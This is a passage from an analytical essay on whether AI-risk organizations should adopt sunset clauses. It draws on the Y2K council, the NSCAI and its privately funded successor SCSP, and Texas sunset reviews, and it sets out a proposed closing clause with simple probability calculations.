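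These bodies finished soon after the date passed. The international centre released its final report on February 16, 2000, and the Senate committee followed on February 29. The president's council stayed a little longer to watch for trouble on leap day, because most century years don't have one and some programs might have missed it. Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000) describes the staff packing boxes, and The IT Law Wiki gives the closing date as March 31.

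Officials had become less worried well before New Year. In February 1999, after ten hearings, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem (1999) wrote that it still "cannot predict what will occur on January 1, 2000". By November, the Y2K council's chairman, John Koskinen, told the House of Representatives that power grids, telephone networks and payment systems would keep working, although "not every system will be fixed" (International Information Programs' *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations* (1999)). After the council's last readiness report, Clinton said he expected "no major national breakdowns" (CBS News' *Clinton Y2K Concerns*).

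The council could lower its estimate because it could count repaired systems. It also risked little by doing so, since it was temporary and good news did not drive away donors. Koskinen had left government in July 1997 and returned only for this task, according to the White House's *Press Briefing by John Koskinen* (1998). He later became city administrator of Washington, DC, and the senators on the committee kept their seats.

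Even after the date had passed, it was unclear whether the original warnings had been right. The Senate committee subtitled its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), "Crisis Averted", which credits the repairs. But a quiet New Year would also have been likely if the danger had been small to begin with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a quiet day had a 90% chance if the danger was serious and people had fixed most of it, and a 99% chance if the danger was never serious. The quiet day then favours the second explanation by only 1.1 to 1. Comparing places that had repaired a lot with places that had repaired little would give much better evidence. Nobody had to settle the question before closing the council, though, because its work was over either way.

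### Why a date tells us less about AI

AI risk has no agreed day of resolution. Take two organizations that each see a 20% chance of a catastrophe. One fears a computer failure on a single night, and if nothing happens, its estimate falls to about zero the next morning. The other fears AI and spreads its 20% evenly over 75 years, so that 1.33 percentage points fall in the first five. If those five years pass safely, its new estimate is

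(0.20 − 0.0133) / (1 − 0.0133) = 0.189

or about 19%. A renewal vote at that point would have almost nothing to go on if it considered only whether the catastrophe had happened.

The date tells more about an organization that expects the danger soon. If it puts half of its 20% in the first five years, then its estimate after a safe period should be

(0.20 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.111

Even this organization would have good reason to exist at 11%. If the catastrophe it fears is extinction, a renewal vote can only take place if extinction hasn't happened. The vote therefore has to be decided on other evidence, such as how often AI systems have evaded control or how well safety techniques have worked. A closing date is useful because it forces someone to look at that evidence.

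### An expired commission and its successor

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. In its final report in March 2021, the commission warned that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete with China in the age of AI. The commission's existence depended on this claim about the danger of falling behind in much the same way that other organizations depend on claims about the danger of losing control of AI.

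The National Security Commission on AI was meant to be temporary. A U.S. Senate bill used the words "temporary organization", and C4ISRNET's *How Congress wants DoD to tackle AI and machine learning in 2019* (2018) reported that it would meet until October 2020. It lasted a year longer, closing on October 1, 2021, according to Leishman's *National Security Commission on AI to Disband in October; Robert Work Quoted* (2021).

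Four days after that date, Schmidt launched the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP). SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021) names Schmidt as head, commission vice chair Robert Work as a board member, and commission executive director Yll Bajraktari as chief executive. SCSP was a private foundation under another Schmidt foundation. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Yll Bajraktari* notes that the team behind the commission's 756-page report would continue its work with Schmidt's own money.

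Most of the leadership moved across:

- NSCAI's *Staff List* names five executive staff. Bajraktari became SCSP's chief executive, and the other four were still on its staff page in August 2026.
- Of the 44 staff biographies on that page, SCSP's *Who We Are*, 12 mention work for the commission. That is 27%, five years later.
- At least seven of the 15 commissioners took a role, with Schmidt as chair, Work on the board and five others among SCSP's current and former advisers.

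SCSP kept the commission's thesis. Bajraktari told a Senate forum in 2023 that SCSP was "carrying forward the mission and work" of the commission, and he repeated the commission's request for $32 billion for non-defence AI research (*Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari*). SCSP's *What We Do* describes a wider remit than the commission's, covering other technologies and concerns beyond national security. SCSP's *About* calls the period up to 2030 "the critical window for shaping the future", but 2030 is a horizon for the competition with China, not a closing date for SCSP.

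The commission closed on its end date, which had no visible effect on its thesis and which nobody had intended to have one. Congress wanted recommendations by a deadline, and Bajraktari titled his letter in the final report "The Beginning of the Beginning" (NSCAI's *Letter from the Executive Director*). Extending the commission would have required Congress to agree, whereas Schmidt could start and fund a successor himself.

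The public also lost some control. In 2020, after the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, sued the commission, a federal court ordered it to hold open meetings and release records. A private foundation has no such duty. In *Playing Both Sides*, EPIC's Winters (2022) described SCSP as a privatized version of the commission and objected that Schmidt had large investments in AI companies. An AI-risk nonprofit with one wealthy backer could avoid its own sunset clause in the same way, by closing and reopening under a new name.

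### Periodic review in Texas

Colorado passed the first general sunset law for state agencies in 1976, and Texas followed in 1977. Under the Texas law most agencies have an expiry date. Before it arrives, a Sunset Advisory Commission reviews whether the state still needs the agency, and the agency closes unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it. Most courts and universities are exempt, according to the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *What does “Sunset” mean?*

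The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* gives totals since 1977:

| Outcome | Number | Share of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of agencies and programmes | 603 | 100% |
| Abolished outright | 42 | 7% |
| Abolished, with functions moved or merged | 54 | 9% |
| Reviews that abolished nothing | At least 507 | At least 84% |

The last row is calculated by subtraction and is not the number of agencies renewed, because Texas reviews many agencies more than once. Outright abolition has also become rare. Texas had abolished 37 agencies outright by about 2013 and has abolished only five since.

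An organization's work may continue after the organization ends. In 2025 the Texas legislature let the Texas Lottery Commission expire after reviewers found that it had been passive and had no clear vision for its future. Another agency now runs the lottery, and a further limited review is due in 2028–29.

Texas's sunset reviews seem to affect how agencies operate more than whether they survive. The legislature has adopted 80% of the Sunset Advisory Commission's recommendations since 2001, and the commission estimates total savings and revenue gains of $1.1 billion since 1985. Both figures come from the commission itself, though it is easy to verify that a recommendation became law. In the terms used for AI organizations, the reviews change strategy much more often than thesis. The same would probably happen at an AI-risk nonprofit, where a reviewer would find it much easier to recommend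 ending a fellowship programme than closing the organization.

Agencies and the people they serve also defend themselves. When reviewers proposed to deregulate or transfer several health-related licensing programmes in 2014–15, they received about 2,500 public comments, according to the Texas Comptroller. A renewal deadline can also let politicians use an agency's survival as leverage. In the 2016–17 cycle, Texas reviewed 24 bodies and passed 17 sunset bills in the regular session. Although nobody seriously thought the state should stop licensing doctors, lawmakers failed to extend the Texas Medical Board until the governor called a special session.

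Dozens of states copied Colorado, but several later repealed or suspended their laws. Critics usually complained that reviews took a lot of legislators' time and closed few agencies. That complaint is fair if the goal is to close agencies, but weaker if the threat of closure makes agencies accept reforms. The Texas figures are consistent with that effect, but it is difficult to prove from them.

### Closures that say nothing about the thesis

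AI-risk organizations that close usually do so because they lose their funding or their host. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom founded in 2005, closed in April 2024. The university's Faculty of Philosophy had stopped the institute from hiring and raising funds in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The dispute was about administration, and the faculty did not say that the institute had overestimated the danger from AI.

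The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for safety laws, was running out of money in 2025. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote that its usual kinds of donor had turned it down and that it would have to shut within 30 days without new funding. Those donors may have still believed that AI is very dangerous but disliked the Center's strategy or preferred another group. The Future Fund closed because the company that financed it went bankrupt.

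An organization's closure is evidence against its thesis only if the closure was more likely with a wrong thesis than with a right one. A closure caused by a university dispute or a bankrupt backer is about equally likely either way, so it should barely change an estimate of AI risk. Likewise, a group's survival is not evidence for its thesis if the group keeps going because of a generous donor. A closure would count against the thesis if the group's reviewers had examined the evidence and found the thesis too weak, and a sunset clause could lead to such a closure.

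### A clause an AI-risk nonprofit could adopt

Texas shows the value of having people outside the agency decide whether to renew it, while SCSP shows that money and staff can keep a thesis going after a closing date. An event is a poor trigger by itself because people can dispute whether it has happened, as they could with the end of MIRI's proposed halt. An organization could avoid that dispute by fixing a closing date, and still allow a specified event to bring the review forward.

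A workable clause might read as follows:

- *Closing date.* The organization closes on December 31, 2031, unless its board renews it for up to four years.
- *Starting record.* When it adopts the clause, it publishes its estimate of the risk and several dated findings that would raise or lower that estimate, with the size of each change.
- *Review.* A year before the closing date, five people who have never worked for the organization or taken its money score the record and publish their own estimates. At least two of them doubt the thesis when they are chosen.
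- *Renewal.* The board needs a two-thirds majority and must publish a new argument that answers the panel. If the panel's median estimate is below a floor set at the start, the board cannot renew the existing mission.
- *Money.* Staff receive six months' pay. Anything left goes to a charity named in advance that does not work on AI.

The floor stops the board from renewing automatically, so it must be reachable. An organization that starts at 20% and sets its floor at 5% would need reassuring evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 4.75 to 1. Four findings of 1.5 to 1 each would be enough, since 1.5⁴ is about 5.1, but only if they were independent, which findings about AI often are not. An organization with a low-risk thesis, such as Narayanan and Kapoor's new lab, would set a ceiling instead.

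The rule about money keeps the founders from using leftover funds to start a successor organization. When they close, US charities must generally pass their remaining assets to other charitable purposes, so they cannot simply refund every donor, but they can choose the recipient beforehand. The founders could still start again, but they would have to raise new money from donors who had seen the panel's report. Paying staff for six months also means they risk less by answering the panel honestly.

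The strongest objection to an end date is that it could close an organization just when it is most needed. A group that adopted a five-year clause at the end of 2022 would close at the end of 2027, when the AI systems in the *AI 2027* scenario become superintelligent. Staff might start leaving a year earlier, and the group's opponents would know when to attack it. Green-Lowe warned that closing the Center for AI Policy would damage its relationships with Congress and make it harder for later advocates to be heard.

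The objection can be made more exact. Let p be the chance that the thesis is right, a the chance that the review wrongly closes the organization if so, and V the resulting loss. Let b be the chance that the review closes it if the thesis is wrong, and C the money and effort this saves. Ignoring the cost of the review itself, the clause is worth having if

(1 − p) × b × C > p × a × V

If p and b are both 50% and a wrongful closure does 20 times as much harm as a rightful one saves, a must be below 2.5%. Few panels are that reliable, and an organization that believes it is helping to prevent extinction would put V far higher than 20 times C.

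But V depends on how hard it is to start again. If a wrongful closure could be reversed within months, so that V was only twice C, the review could be wrong up to 25% of the time. SCSP took four days, but it had a billionaire's support and a team already in place. A small lobbying group would take much longer and might never recover its contacts.

An emergency extension to the end date would help, for example one extra year if leading companies announced that AI was doing most of their research. The panel, not the board, would have to grant it, because an organization convinced that AI is about to become catastrophic will tend to see an emergency. For a small group that expects the danger within a few years, even an extendable end date may be too risky. Such a group could start by setting closing dates for its programmes, as MIRI could have done in 2017 for the research it abandoned in 2020.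 It could also require an outside review of its thesis on a fixed date, without making closure the default.
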